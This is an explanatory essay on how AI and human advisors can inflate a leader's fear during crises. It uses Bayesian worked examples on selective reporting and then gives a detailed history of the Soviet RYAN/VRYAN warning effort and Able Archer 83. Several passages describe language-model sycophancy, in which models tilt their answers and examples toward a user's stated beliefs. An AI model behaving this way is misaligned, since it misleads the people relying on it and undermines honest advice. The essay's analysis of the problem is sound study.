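# AI advisors that confirm what leaders already fear during crises

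## How advice can strengthen a belief without new evidence

A head of government who fears that a rival state is about to attack will usually ask for an assessment from an intelligence chief, a group of analysts or, increasingly, a computer program. If the assessment rates an attack as likely, the leader becomes more confident that one is coming. That is reasonable if the advisor examined what the rival was doing and found preparations for war. If the advisor instead started from the leader's fear, or chose what to report because of it, the leader becomes more confident without having learned anything, and the written assessment can look the same in both cases.

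Writers most often cite cases from the Cold War, above all RYAN, the Soviet intelligence effort of the 1980s to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Language models have made the question relevant again, because they tend to agree with their users and armed forces now take advice from software.

A *decision-support system* is software that gathers, weighs or summarises information for a person who makes the decision. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes military versions that analyse intelligence, recommend targets and rank courses of action for commanders. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists early warning of preparations for war among the tasks that officials and vendors have proposed for such systems, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military has embraced them.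 Because a person still decides, a bad system does much of its damage through that person's beliefs.

### Ten indicators and one rule

How far should a piece of evidence move a belief? The answer depends on two quantities. The *prior* is how likely someone thinks a claim is before seeing the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins them, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

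revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The CIA tried this rule on intelligence estimates in 1967. Zlotnick explained it to other analysts in *A Theorem for Prediction* using two boxes of poker chips. The first box is 60% red and 40% blue, and the second is 40% red and 60% blue. The probability of drawing a red chip is 0.6 from the first box and 0.4 from the second, so a red chip has a likelihood ratio of 3/2 in favor of the first. Someone who thought the two boxes equally likely before seeing a red chip should then give odds of 3 to 2 on the first.

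A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds that the leader's belief is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. *Disconfirming evidence* is evidence that is more probable if the belief is false than if it is true. It includes the absence of expected signs. If a leader fears an invasion, an empty railway siding where the invading army should be loading its tanks is evidence against one, but few people would think to report it.

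Suppose a leader puts the probability of attack at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The warning service watches ten *indicators*, which are observable events that it treats as possible signs of attack. Each one shows alarm with probability 0.6 if the rival plans an attack and 0.4 if it does not. As in the poker chip example, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3/2 and a quiet indicator has a ratio of 2/3. This week four indicators show alarm and six are quiet.

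Four alarms multiply the odds by (3/2)⁴, or about 5.1. Six quiet reports multiply them by (2/3)⁶, or about 0.09. Together they multiply the odds by 4/9, so the odds of attack fall from 1/19 to 4/171, and the probability falls from 5% to about 2%. A leader who reads the full file should therefore be somewhat less worried.

Suppose instead that the advisor passes on only the four alarms. A leader who believes they are the whole file multiplies odds of 1/19 by 5.1 and arrives at a probability of about 21%. That estimate is nine times too high, even though every report the leader received is true and the leader made no error in reasoning. Passing on the evidence that fits a belief and leaving out the rest is called *selective reporting*.

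The arithmetic assumes that, whether or not the rival plans an attack, one alarm does not make another more likely. If two indicators respond to the same troop movement, counting both overstates the evidence, which is why the CIA's method treated several reports of one event as a single item. The arithmetic also assumes that the reader follows the rule, but people tend to revise their estimates by less than it requires. Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which students judged how strongly each item in a scenario pointed to war. When those judgments together implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, the students typically settled on about 2 to 1. A real leader might therefore stop well short of 21%, but would still have raised their estimate when the evidence supported lowering it.

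A leader who knows what the advisor left out can correct for it. If the leader knows that the service watches ten indicators and that the advisor passes on every alarm and nothing else, then four alarms in the folder mean that the other six indicators were quiet. Multiplying the odds of an attack by (2/3)⁶ brings the estimate back to 2%. The leader can recover only part of the missing information if the advisor always picks exactly four alarms when at least four went off. The folder then shows only that at least four of the ten indicators went off, which happens about 95% of the time before an attack and 62% of the time otherwise, so the estimate is about 7%.

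People often fail to correct for selectively presented evidence, even when they know how it was selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only when needed to show at least three. Participants were told this rule and had to pass a quiz on it. In one task, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, and a correct inference about the two hidden numbers gave an estimate of 110. The median estimate was 120, compared with 110 in a group that also saw stand-in values for the hidden numbers. Some participants corrected fully, but many others averaged only the numbers they saw. Feedback on earlier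 rounds did not help, but a reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the error by about half. Participants apparently had not thought about those numbers, and a leader reading a set of alarming reports has less to remind them of missing evidence than Enke's participants had.

### Confirmation bias, sycophancy and automation bias

Three terms used in writing about AI advice are easy to confuse. *Confirmation bias* is a person's tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. *Automation bias* is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Confirmation bias can occur without AI, and automation bias can lead leaders to accept advice that contradicts their beliefs.

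Sycophancy is the hardest to define, because a leader's opinion can carry information. The leader may have read a cable or spoken to an ambassador, and a sensible advisor would take that into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore identifies the fault as giving a user's assertion more weight than the evidence behind it warrants. *BASIL* (2025) similarly treats the user's stated belief as evidence and compares the model's change in odds with what Bayes' rule would allow. But even when the advisor gives the leader's opinion a fair weight, its answer can mislead the leader. If the advisor counts the leader's worry as a likelihood ratio of 2, its estimate rises from 2.3%, based on the file alone, to 4.5%. A leader who then treats the 4.5% as an outside check on the same worry counts that worry twice.

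An agreeable chatbot can strengthen a leader's fears even if the leader has no wish to have them confirmed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze a user who reasons perfectly, forms a hypothesis from some first evidence and shares it with a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and return examples drawn from the world as it is, so the user would eventually settle on the hypothesis that best fits the world. The agreeable chatbot instead returns examples that would be expected if the user's hypothesis were true. The user mistakes them for a fair, independent sample, applies Bayes' rule correctly and grows surer with each exchange, without any confirmation bias. Averaged across many such users, whose hypotheses vary as the first evidence allows, the distribution of belief stays the same. So a leader who first expected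 war and a leader who first expected peace would both become more certain, but as a pair they would be no nearer the truth.

The evidence that soldiers defer to machines is weaker than the concern about automation bias would suggest. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested only errors of commission, where people act on a wrong output, and not errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. In their experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answers. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Both groups failed to take correct advice far more often, at a rate of about 45%. Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes, the American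 warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

The cadets were slow to change their answers, but that stubbornness offers little protection against an AI advisor that confirms what a leader already believes, because accepting its advice doesn't require the leader to change an answer.

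The three tendencies can also compound. A frightened leader asks what signs of attack there are, but not which are missing. The model's reply leans toward the fear in the question. The leader takes the reply as an impartial machine's finding, becomes more frightened, and lets that fear shape the next question. Probasco and colleagues warn commanders that a system's biases can align with those of its operators and grow. If each tendency only doubled the odds, none would look dramatic on its own, but together they would raise the leader's estimate in the ten-indicator example from 2% to about 16%.

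### A false premise, a filtered file and a faulty signal

A wrong assessment can come from a false premise built into the system rather than from flattery, and the remedy depends on the source of the error. Suppose the designers assumed that a competent attacker would hide all preparations, so that a quiet indicator is not evidence either way. They would give each quiet report a likelihood ratio of 1. Given all ten reports, the system would then return 21%, the same figure the leader reached from the four alarms alone. Someone would have to question the designers' assumption, because the system already has all ten reports and asking for more of them would not correct the error.

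Premises can also enter an analysis through judgments that look technical, such as ratings of how reliable a source is. Zlotnick warned that an analyst who lets an opinion about the hypothesis shape those ratings enters "a circular rut from which no mathematics can rescue him". The analyst rates reports as reliable because they fit the fear, then counts them as support for it, and the circular reasoning looks like a calculation.

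In selective reporting, the premises may be sound and the instruments accurate, but people leave out some of the information as they report it up to leaders. The remedy is to recover the whole file, or at least the rule someone used to decide what to leave out.

A faulty signal is a separate problem because it can mislead a leader without any flattery. If two of the six quiet indicators malfunction and show alarm, the system counts six alarms and four quiet reports, and an honest advisor with a sound method reports about an 11% chance of attack. The remedy is a second instrument that does not share the fault, or an operator who doubts the first, as in the missile false alarms of 1979 and 1983. The failures do reinforce one another, since people who are sure that an attack is coming will forward alarms more readily and more easily believe a false one.

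### What a crisis adds

A leader with only minutes to decide will not send for the other six reports or have a sensor tested. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, describes decision-makers in crises falling back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling. It adds that officers and analysts may anchor on the first information they receive. Mental load matters as well as time pressure. Enke found that participants overlooked hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to handle, even though working out the hidden ones was no harder.

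Evidence may also become less informative as a crisis peaks. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of a great power that has been threatening a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops toward the border. By then the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion. Troops would move in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A system that still uses its peacetime ratio will treat the movement as strong evidence of invasion.

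False premises survive because wars are rare. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against a vast record, while Probasco and colleagues estimate that someone forecasting uprisings has, at most, hundreds of past cases to draw on. Surprise attacks between great powers are even rarer. Zlotnick pointed out that the status quo usually holds from one week to the next, so a warning method may pass many tests that include no event of the kind it is meant to predict. A year without an attack also does not refute a leader's belief that the enemy is waiting.

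The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that missing a real attack would do fifty times as much harm as a needless alert. Alerting the forces then makes sense at any probability above 1 in 51, just under 2%, and the probability based on the full and honest file is already 2.3%. The fear of missing an attack belongs in this decision, but an advisor who also inflates the probability to be safe counts the same caution twice. This error matters most when the leader is considering a pre-emptive strike, because acting on a false alarm would then start a war.

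Subordinates can see what the leader expects. The Chatham House study uses the term "conformity bias" for the tendency of staff in a hierarchy to follow superiors without questioning them. An officer who raises a false alarm is seen as vigilant, but one who repeatedly reports no threat in the week before an attack ends their career and perhaps does much wider harm. Selective reporting can arise from these incentives without anyone intending to deceive.

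### When the fear is right

Sometimes an attack is coming, and Zlotnick names Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the invasion of South Korea in 1950 as the kind of event that warning analysis exists to catch. In Cuba in 1962, the error was to underestimate the threat. Refugees claimed to have seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick observes that an analyst may well have doubted them because shipping missiles there seemed too foolish for Moscow. When the CIA later applied Bayes' rule to the evidence from 1962, the odds against such shipments fell from ten to one at the start of the year to three to one in mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October.

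An advisor built to soothe would have failed that autumn as badly as one built to agree fails in a false alarm. If its answer would be the same whatever the file contained, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the leader no evidence. Making a model resist its user is not enough either. Shapira and colleagues found that models which gave way less often to a user's claims also tended to revise less when a reliable source corrected them, and that instructions meant to stop models from giving way also made them less responsive to correction. An advisor should report all ten indicators, the four alarms and the six quiet ones, whether or not the leader fears war.

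## The Soviet RYAN program: a computer model and a worldwide search for signs of attack

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The Politburo approved one, and it went online in 1979. Two years later the KGB made it a top priority to look abroad for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", refers to the whole effort, while VRYAN, with an added V for "surprise", refers to the computer model within it. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, so readers can easily think that one machine both assessed the balance of power and searched for signs of attack.

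### A score for Soviet power

Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government kept the report secret until 2015, and the released version omits passages that appear to have identified the board's sources.

According to the board, military and economic specialists built the model around 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The board did not know what each one was, but understood that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo received a monthly report.

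The model fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The program's experts believed that the USSR would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. Below the critical level of 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. Some KGB officers had at first expected technical progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

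Because the score was a ratio, it could fall even if Soviet power stayed the same. A one-third increase in American power would have lowered it from 60 to 45.

### From weakness to attack

A measure of relative strength reveals little about what the stronger side intends to do. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they read a falling score as growing danger. Better economic figures could raise the score and ease their alarm, but no figure entered into the model could provide evidence against that assumption.

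An analyst who assumes that superiority leads to attack does not consider how likely the same evidence would be if no attack were planned. The American military build-up of the early 1980s, for example, would have lowered the Soviet score whether Washington was planning an attack or trying to deter one. Suppose the probability of such a build-up was 0.9 if the United States planned to attack and 0.7 if it did not. The likelihood ratio would then be 9/7, which would raise an estimated 2% probability of attack to only 2.6%.

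Evidence about American intentions did exist. The United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the USSR. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer), a collection of East German intelligence documents with commentary, also describes a Politburo meeting in May 1983. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, judged there that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and added that Canada, Britain, France and West Germany opposed a first strike. Such evidence bears directly on the premise, but it doesn't change a country's share of industrial and military power.

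The score itself may have been roughly right. The board thought an accurate model would have shown the USSR to be highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. The Soviet air force kept no bombers on runway alert, and only 15% to 18% of the missile submarines were on patrol or heading to patrol areas. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required.

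Better data would therefore not have reassured the Politburo. The weak step was inferring American intent from Soviet vulnerability, even on the board's figures. A quarter of 6,100 nuclear warheads is about 1,500, and an American president considering a first strike would have had to expect that many in retaliation.

Wider consultation inside the KGB might not have exposed the problem either. The board reports that many senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations about their leaders' alarm. Officers at headquarters still agreed that the Americans might strike if they became much stronger than the USSR. The board also suspected that a model meant to measure a confusing balance of power scientifically would have appealed to the top Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. Soviet doctrine held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons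 gained an overwhelming advantage, which made a mistake more dangerous.

### The catalogue of 292 indicators

The other half of RYAN relied on people. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and from late 1982 the Soviet leader, told a KGB conference that Ronald Reagan's new administration was actively preparing for war. He gave a special KGB institute until November to define the task and write instructions for the stations abroad. The institute protested that it needed more time, and some field officers later felt that the rush had produced poorly conceived instructions.

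In August 1984, KGB general Lev Shapkin told the Stasi, East Germany's security and intelligence service, that the ideal source would be an agent close enough to the American leadership to report a decision to attack. Without one, he explained, the KGB had to watch for outward signs. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, recorded this in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984).

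The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) sorted the signs into politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. A few would have been hard to explain away, such as crews loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft that were not normally on alert. Many others had ordinary causes. Officers were to look for large numbers of official cars in the White House parking lot, former presidents arriving in Washington, blood donation campaigns and the mass slaughter of livestock. They were also to note the closing of the largest museums, "maybe under the pretext of repair work", which made the most likely innocent explanation for a closure part of the sign.

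*The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, Fischer's study for the CIA, connects this method to the German invasion of 1941. Stalin had received detailed and timely warnings but interpreted them too hopefully. He also distrusted secret sources, because the enemy might control them, and wanted indirect signs that nobody could fake. His chief of military intelligence proposed watching the price of mutton in occupied Europe. He reasoned that a German army preparing for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, and that slaughtering the sheep would flood the market with cheap meat. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter, so the absence of cheap mutton was not evidence against an invasion.

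Fischer thinks the memory of 1941 was probably one reason RYAN used an explicit worst-case method. Some of RYAN's indicators also resembled the mutton test. The KGB told its London station to monitor the price paid for blood, on the theory that blood banks would stock up before a war. British donors were not paid, so there was no price to monitor.

Some of the signs overlapped. One late meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, could set off four indicators in the catalogue: an extraordinary session, frequent visits by senior officials, the presence of most council members in Washington, and a full parking lot. An analyst who counted each one would treat a single meeting as four pieces of evidence.

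The list was also long enough that it could produce frequent false alarms by chance. Schaefer and colleagues put the catalogue at 292 indicators, and the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) counted 226 of them as covered to some degree. If each of those 226 had a 5% chance of raising an alarm in any month for ordinary reasons, independently of the others, an average peaceful month would bring about eleven alarms, and only about one month in 100,000 would bring none. At that rate, a station ordered to report alarming signs would almost always have had something to send.

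The Stasi's report states that officers could evaluate unusual events only against a continuously monitored normal situation. It also made the search for a smaller set of "key indicators" a project for that year, five years after RYAN began. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights, or set a number of alarms that would mean an attack was coming.

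### When every outcome counts as a sign

The Stasi's proposed additions to the catalogue in 1986 included both a decrease and an increase in travel between West Germany and West Berlin. Including both can be reasonable, because a departure from normal in either direction may mean something, but normal travel must then count as evidence against an attack.

For Western intelligence services, the signs on the list included more intensive spying on the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and reduced activity by intelligence officers stationed abroad. They also included efforts to keep to the usual routine when other changes had led the Stasi to expect more activity. In a tense week, an officer watching these services could therefore report more, less or unchanged activity as a sign of attack.

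The three outcomes cannot all be evidence for the same conclusion. Together they cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 1 whether or not an attack is coming. Suppose the probability of increased activity is 0.5 before an attack and 0.3 otherwise, and the probability of reduced activity is 0.2 before an attack and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of unchanged activity must then be 0.3 before an attack and 0.6 otherwise. Unchanged activity is therefore half as likely before an attack as at other times, so observing it should halve the odds of an attack.

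The KGB and the Stasi were not reassured even by some of their best information. According to Schaefer and colleagues, both services had agents at NATO headquarters and knew the alliance's alert procedures in detail. NATO had designed these procedures to give warning of a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence, but the two services declared that NATO's "crisis management" could serve an attacker just as well.

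Shapkin gave a better reason for not relying on an absence of warning signs. About a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily produce every sign on the list. Shapkin wanted to limit the list to steps an attacker could not skip. If the KGB had managed to produce such a list, a month without any of those steps would have been strong evidence that no attack was coming.

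### What the stations sent to Moscow

Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer at the KGB's London station who was secretly working for British intelligence, described how the search sustained itself. In a passage that Schaefer and colleagues quote, he says that officers had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it", and that headquarters was then "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more". Fischer cites British intelligence sources who feared that the KGB would magnify the effect of Washington's harsh language, because its reports tended to confirm what Moscow already believed.

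The stations were supposed to find out whether NATO was preparing for war, but headquarters made plain in its orders which answer it expected. In February 1983 it told the heads of stations that RYAN had "acquired an especial degree of urgency" and instructed them to keep a permanent watch, using their entire operational staff. The board also cites a former KGB officer who, on a course for senior officers, had read an order to collect more intelligence because there was information that NATO was preparing for a "third world war".

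Andropov was less certain in private. In 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to checkmate the USSR without fighting, but added, "Maybe I am wrong." An officer who read only the urgent cables would have had no reason to think Andropov had doubts, and reporting that nothing was happening would perhaps have seemed riskier than it was.

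An alarming report is weak evidence if the officer would have sent it whether or not an attack was coming. Suppose a station sent an alarming report in 95% of the months before an attack and in 90% of ordinary months. Each report would then raise the odds of an attack by only about 6%. Headquarters had written the orders, so it was well placed to allow for this, but by Gordievsky's account it took the reports as confirmation.

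Other evidence supports the account of Gordievsky, who as a defector may not have been impartial. Fischer notes that the intelligence services concerned have not challenged the published cables, and that memoirs by a former Soviet ambassador and two former KGB officers are consistent with his account. Some of the alarming material also came from the United States itself. The board found an FBI statement that American agencies running double agents had sometimes passed the Soviets documents that could suggest the United States was able, and intended, to strike first.

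### Doubts in East Berlin

Wolf called RYAN a costly waste of time in his memoir, according to *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024), an article in the Spanish history journal *Ayer*. Wolf's memoir appeared in 1997, years after East Germany ceased to exist, and the Stasi's records are less clear about what he thought while RYAN was running.

In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Jones reads Wolf's note of August 1984 as evidence of scepticism about the indicators and about Soviet computers. But the note attributes most of the doubts to Shapkin, a KGB general, who warned that a large number of indicators could mislead the services and that, in Soviet experience, ambitious computer projects might never be completed. A passage on the need to check whether events really amount to a crisis describes the duties of a new KGB unit. Whatever Wolf believed, his service said it was "in full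 agreement" with the Soviet proposals and promised to match its catalogue to the KGB's.

The 1986 Stasi report states that the service covered 226 indicators, or 77%, but had no reliable way to monitor the West's strategic nuclear forces. This was a more serious weakness than any in the memoir. Anyone who saw only the percentage would have thought the system nearly complete.

RYAN reports did eventually include reassuring news. Monthly Soviet summaries from August 1986 to April 1989 survive, and Jones finds that they described a 1987 NATO exercise as an exercise. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, said that the program had amounted to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the USSR in the next few days. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and seeking arms agreements, so these reports are poor evidence of what officers felt able to send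 in 1983.

### Did software nearly cause a war?

According to the headline of Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the program helped the country decide when to launch a nuclear war. The claim has some basis in the board's report, whose summary describes VRYAN as a means of warning when Soviet strength had fallen so far that "a preemptive Soviet attack might be justified". A partly censored passage adds that the USSR would attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the released text does not show where that information came from.

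In the same pages, however, the board says it could not establish how far the model influenced the Politburo. It found no apparent link between VRYAN and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo drew up contingency plans based on the model's assessments. The lowest score the board reports is 45, which is still above the critical level.

Colom Piella goes further and argues that RYAN was not operating during the crisis of 1983. On this account, it began in 1979 as research into using computers for intelligence analysis, became operational only in 1984 and may never have worked fully. The best evidence comes from Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, who told the Stasi in autumn 1983 that the KGB had compiled seven binders of indicators but had not decided how to select or weight them, or where to process them. The KGB created its special RYAN division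 only in July 1984, and the Stasi issued its main order on the subject in February 1985.

Colom Piella also suspects that the model comparing Soviet and American power was a separate system. A 1990 interview places such a model in the Ministry of Defence, while RYAN's computers were at the KGB. Gordievsky may have confused the two, and Washington may have repeated the mistake. Colom Piella acknowledges that the German files cannot confirm this. The board, however, attributes the model to the KGB, and Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) reports that in early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate was using a computer program that was already several years old.

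Much of the disagreement over dates depends on what "operational" means. Colom Piella accepts that the cables of February 1983 are genuine and suggests that Moscow may have wanted data to develop or test its indicators. Kryuchkov's remarks confirm that the KGB had asked stations to report on the signs every two weeks. So officers were collecting signs of attack in 1983, but the KGB had no settled method, by computer or otherwise, for judging what the signs meant together. This is strong evidence against the idea that software turned the indicators into a warning of war. The reports could still have done harm, because alarmed leaders could read them one at a time.

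### RYAN as a warning about AI

In *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank presents RYAN as a warning to the Pentagon. He argues that a program built on false assumptions amplified Soviet leaders' fears, and asks what will happen when armed forces use AI to shape policy.

Blank's account does not fully match the evidence. He says the Soviets fed the 292 indicators into the model, but nothing in the board's report or the Stasi records shows that they did. He says Soviet leaders considered the balance stable at a score of 70, while the board gives 60 as safe and 70 as desirable. He also says the score reached 45 by 1983, while the board dates this to 1984. Blank presents the low score as one reason Soviet leaders feared an attack during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held in November 1983, but the board's date does not show that they had seen that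 score by then.

Blank's claim that RYAN attempted to automate policy doesn't hold up either, because RYAN has no known link to military plans. The claim that RYAN amplified existing fear is plausible for the stations, where Gordievsky describes this happening, but unproven for the computer model.

Two of Blank's lessons still hold after these corrections. The beliefs of the people who build a system shape its results, and a model of an adversary's actions can be no better than its builders' understanding of that adversary's intentions. VRYAN is a good example of both, even if the Politburo gave it little attention.

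Blank also asks how to stop people with an agenda, such as Andropov, from biasing the data. That concern applies more to the stations than to the model. VRYAN could have alarmed its readers even with accurate data, because they would have interpreted the score using the same premise. The officers who sent Moscow what it wanted more closely resemble a language model that has learned to agree through preference training, in which developers train a model to produce answers that human raters prefer.

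## Able Archer 83: two sides that read the same events by their own assumptions

Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, was an annual NATO command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchange orders and messages but do not move troops. Staff practised the change from conventional to nuclear war while KGB officers abroad were looking for signs of a surprise attack. Some historians think war came dangerously close because Soviet commanders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Others think the Soviets watched it calmly.

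Jones (2013) published NATO's summary of the exercise script in *The 1983 War Scare*. In the script, an enemy called Orange, representing the Warsaw Pact, had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, attacked NATO along its whole front and used chemical weapons. NATO's commander requested nuclear weapons on 8 November, and the players used them the next morning against fixed targets in Eastern Europe. Orange kept advancing, so they used more on the morning of 11 November, and the exercise ended on schedule.

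### A rehearsal with new features

Jones lists several features of the exercise that were not routine, although Western officials often described it that way. During the same autumn series of manoeuvres, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. In Able Archer itself, staff moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones. They also tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, which included consulting small teams in Washington and London. Officers several times mistakenly called B-52 flights "strikes", which could have led an eavesdropper to think the bombers were on nuclear missions.

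The 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which also describes the VRYAN model, adds two details. Earlier exercises had begun with forces already at general alert, but before Able Archer 83, NATO sent messages that moved forces on paper from normal readiness to general alert in stages. The board also heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

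Some of this was less new than it sounds. The airlift was part of Reforger, a reinforcement exercise the United States was holding for the fifteenth time. According to NATO's summary, Able Archer also simulated less nuclear fighting than in previous years because the script began at a lower level of crisis.

According to a telegram that Oleg Gordievsky later published, KGB headquarters told its London station on 5 November that an attack might come only seven to ten days after a preliminary decision. It asked the station to look for alerts at bases and new channels of communication. A rehearsal for the start of a war produces such signs by design. They were likely to appear that week whether NATO was practising or preparing to attack, so seeing them was almost no evidence of an attack.

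Soviet officers had reasons not to dismiss an exercise as harmless. Their own army had used exercises to move troops into position before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The board notes that when the Warsaw Pact practised against a NATO surprise attack, the attack always began from a large training manoeuvre. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, points to a KGB directive of February 1983 which warned that the West might prepare a strike "under the guise of maneuvers, training". Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary at the time, recalled a similar alarm at an annual North Korean exercise. Everybody knew it was only an exercise, but he asked, "What if it isn't?"

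### The Soviet alert

The board found that Warsaw Pact forces reacted on a scale not seen in earlier years. Helicopters took nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. Some air units went on 30-minute readiness around the clock. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. It flew more than 36 of those missions, many more than in previous years. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) ordered their stations in Western Europe to report on activity at American bases. The alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

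The Soviet alert began before the exercise did. *Editorial Note*, an appendix to the State Department's published records of US-Soviet relations, reprints a 1989 memorandum by General Leonard Perroots that dates the alert to the evening of 2 November. Writers have often confused the dates. *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, uses a US Air Force report to correct a historian who had the exercise itself starting on 2 November. The new release procedures and the careless talk of "strikes" therefore came too late to set off the alert. Soviet commanders were responding to an exercise they knew was coming, to the earlier autumn manoeuvres, or to a bad year in general, including a false report of American missiles from one of their own warning systems six weeks before.

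The Soviet reaction was also partial, as American intelligence saw no large mobilisation of the kind it expected before a Warsaw Pact attack. The board took this partial reaction as a sign that Moscow was unsure of American intentions. Soviet forces had prepared either to strike first or to strike back while trying not to provoke the attack they feared.

### General Perroots's decision

Perroots was the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe. On 5 November he read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert and that each regiment was to arm one squadron. If the order applied everywhere, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never carried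 before.

General Billy Minter, who commanded the air force in Europe, asked whether to put real American forces on higher alert in response. Perroots advised against it, saying the evidence was insufficient and they should keep watching. A second report arrived on 2 December, three weeks after the exercise. It described an alert of the Soviet air army in Poland that had included preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". If he had known this in November, Perroots wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given".

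Better information about the aircraft might have led to a worse decision. Armed bombers were evidence that the Soviets were about to attack, but also that they were afraid of being attacked. Raising the American alert would have been a sensible precaution against an attack, but if the Soviets were afraid, it would have confirmed their fear. Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin from the NATO alert stage called State Orange, which American forces were simulating that week. Perroots had no guidance about such fears. The board concluded that the officers in charge "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance".

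Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, suggest that this restraint may have ended the scare. The restraint removed one way for the alerts to escalate. But the Soviet alert ended on the same day as the exercise, as one would also expect if Moscow had only been waiting for it to finish.

### How American analysts explained the alert

US intelligence agencies issued their first joint estimate of these events in May 1984, six months later. They wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States", and repeated this almost word for word in August. They judged that Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda, meant to discredit American policy and stir up opposition to new missiles in Europe.

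The May estimate listed several unusual Soviet activities, including large exercises, new military measures and shrill warnings of war. The analysts judged that each one had a military or political purpose "sufficient to explain it". Even if they were right about every item, dismissing the items one at a time may have kept them from considering the combined weight of the evidence. Suppose that five such activities were each 1.5 times as likely if Soviet leaders were afraid as if they were not, and that an analyst initially put the probability of fear at 10%. Any one of the activities would raise that estimate only to 14%, but all five would raise it to 46%. The increase would be smaller if the activities had a common cause, such as the arrival of the American missiles.

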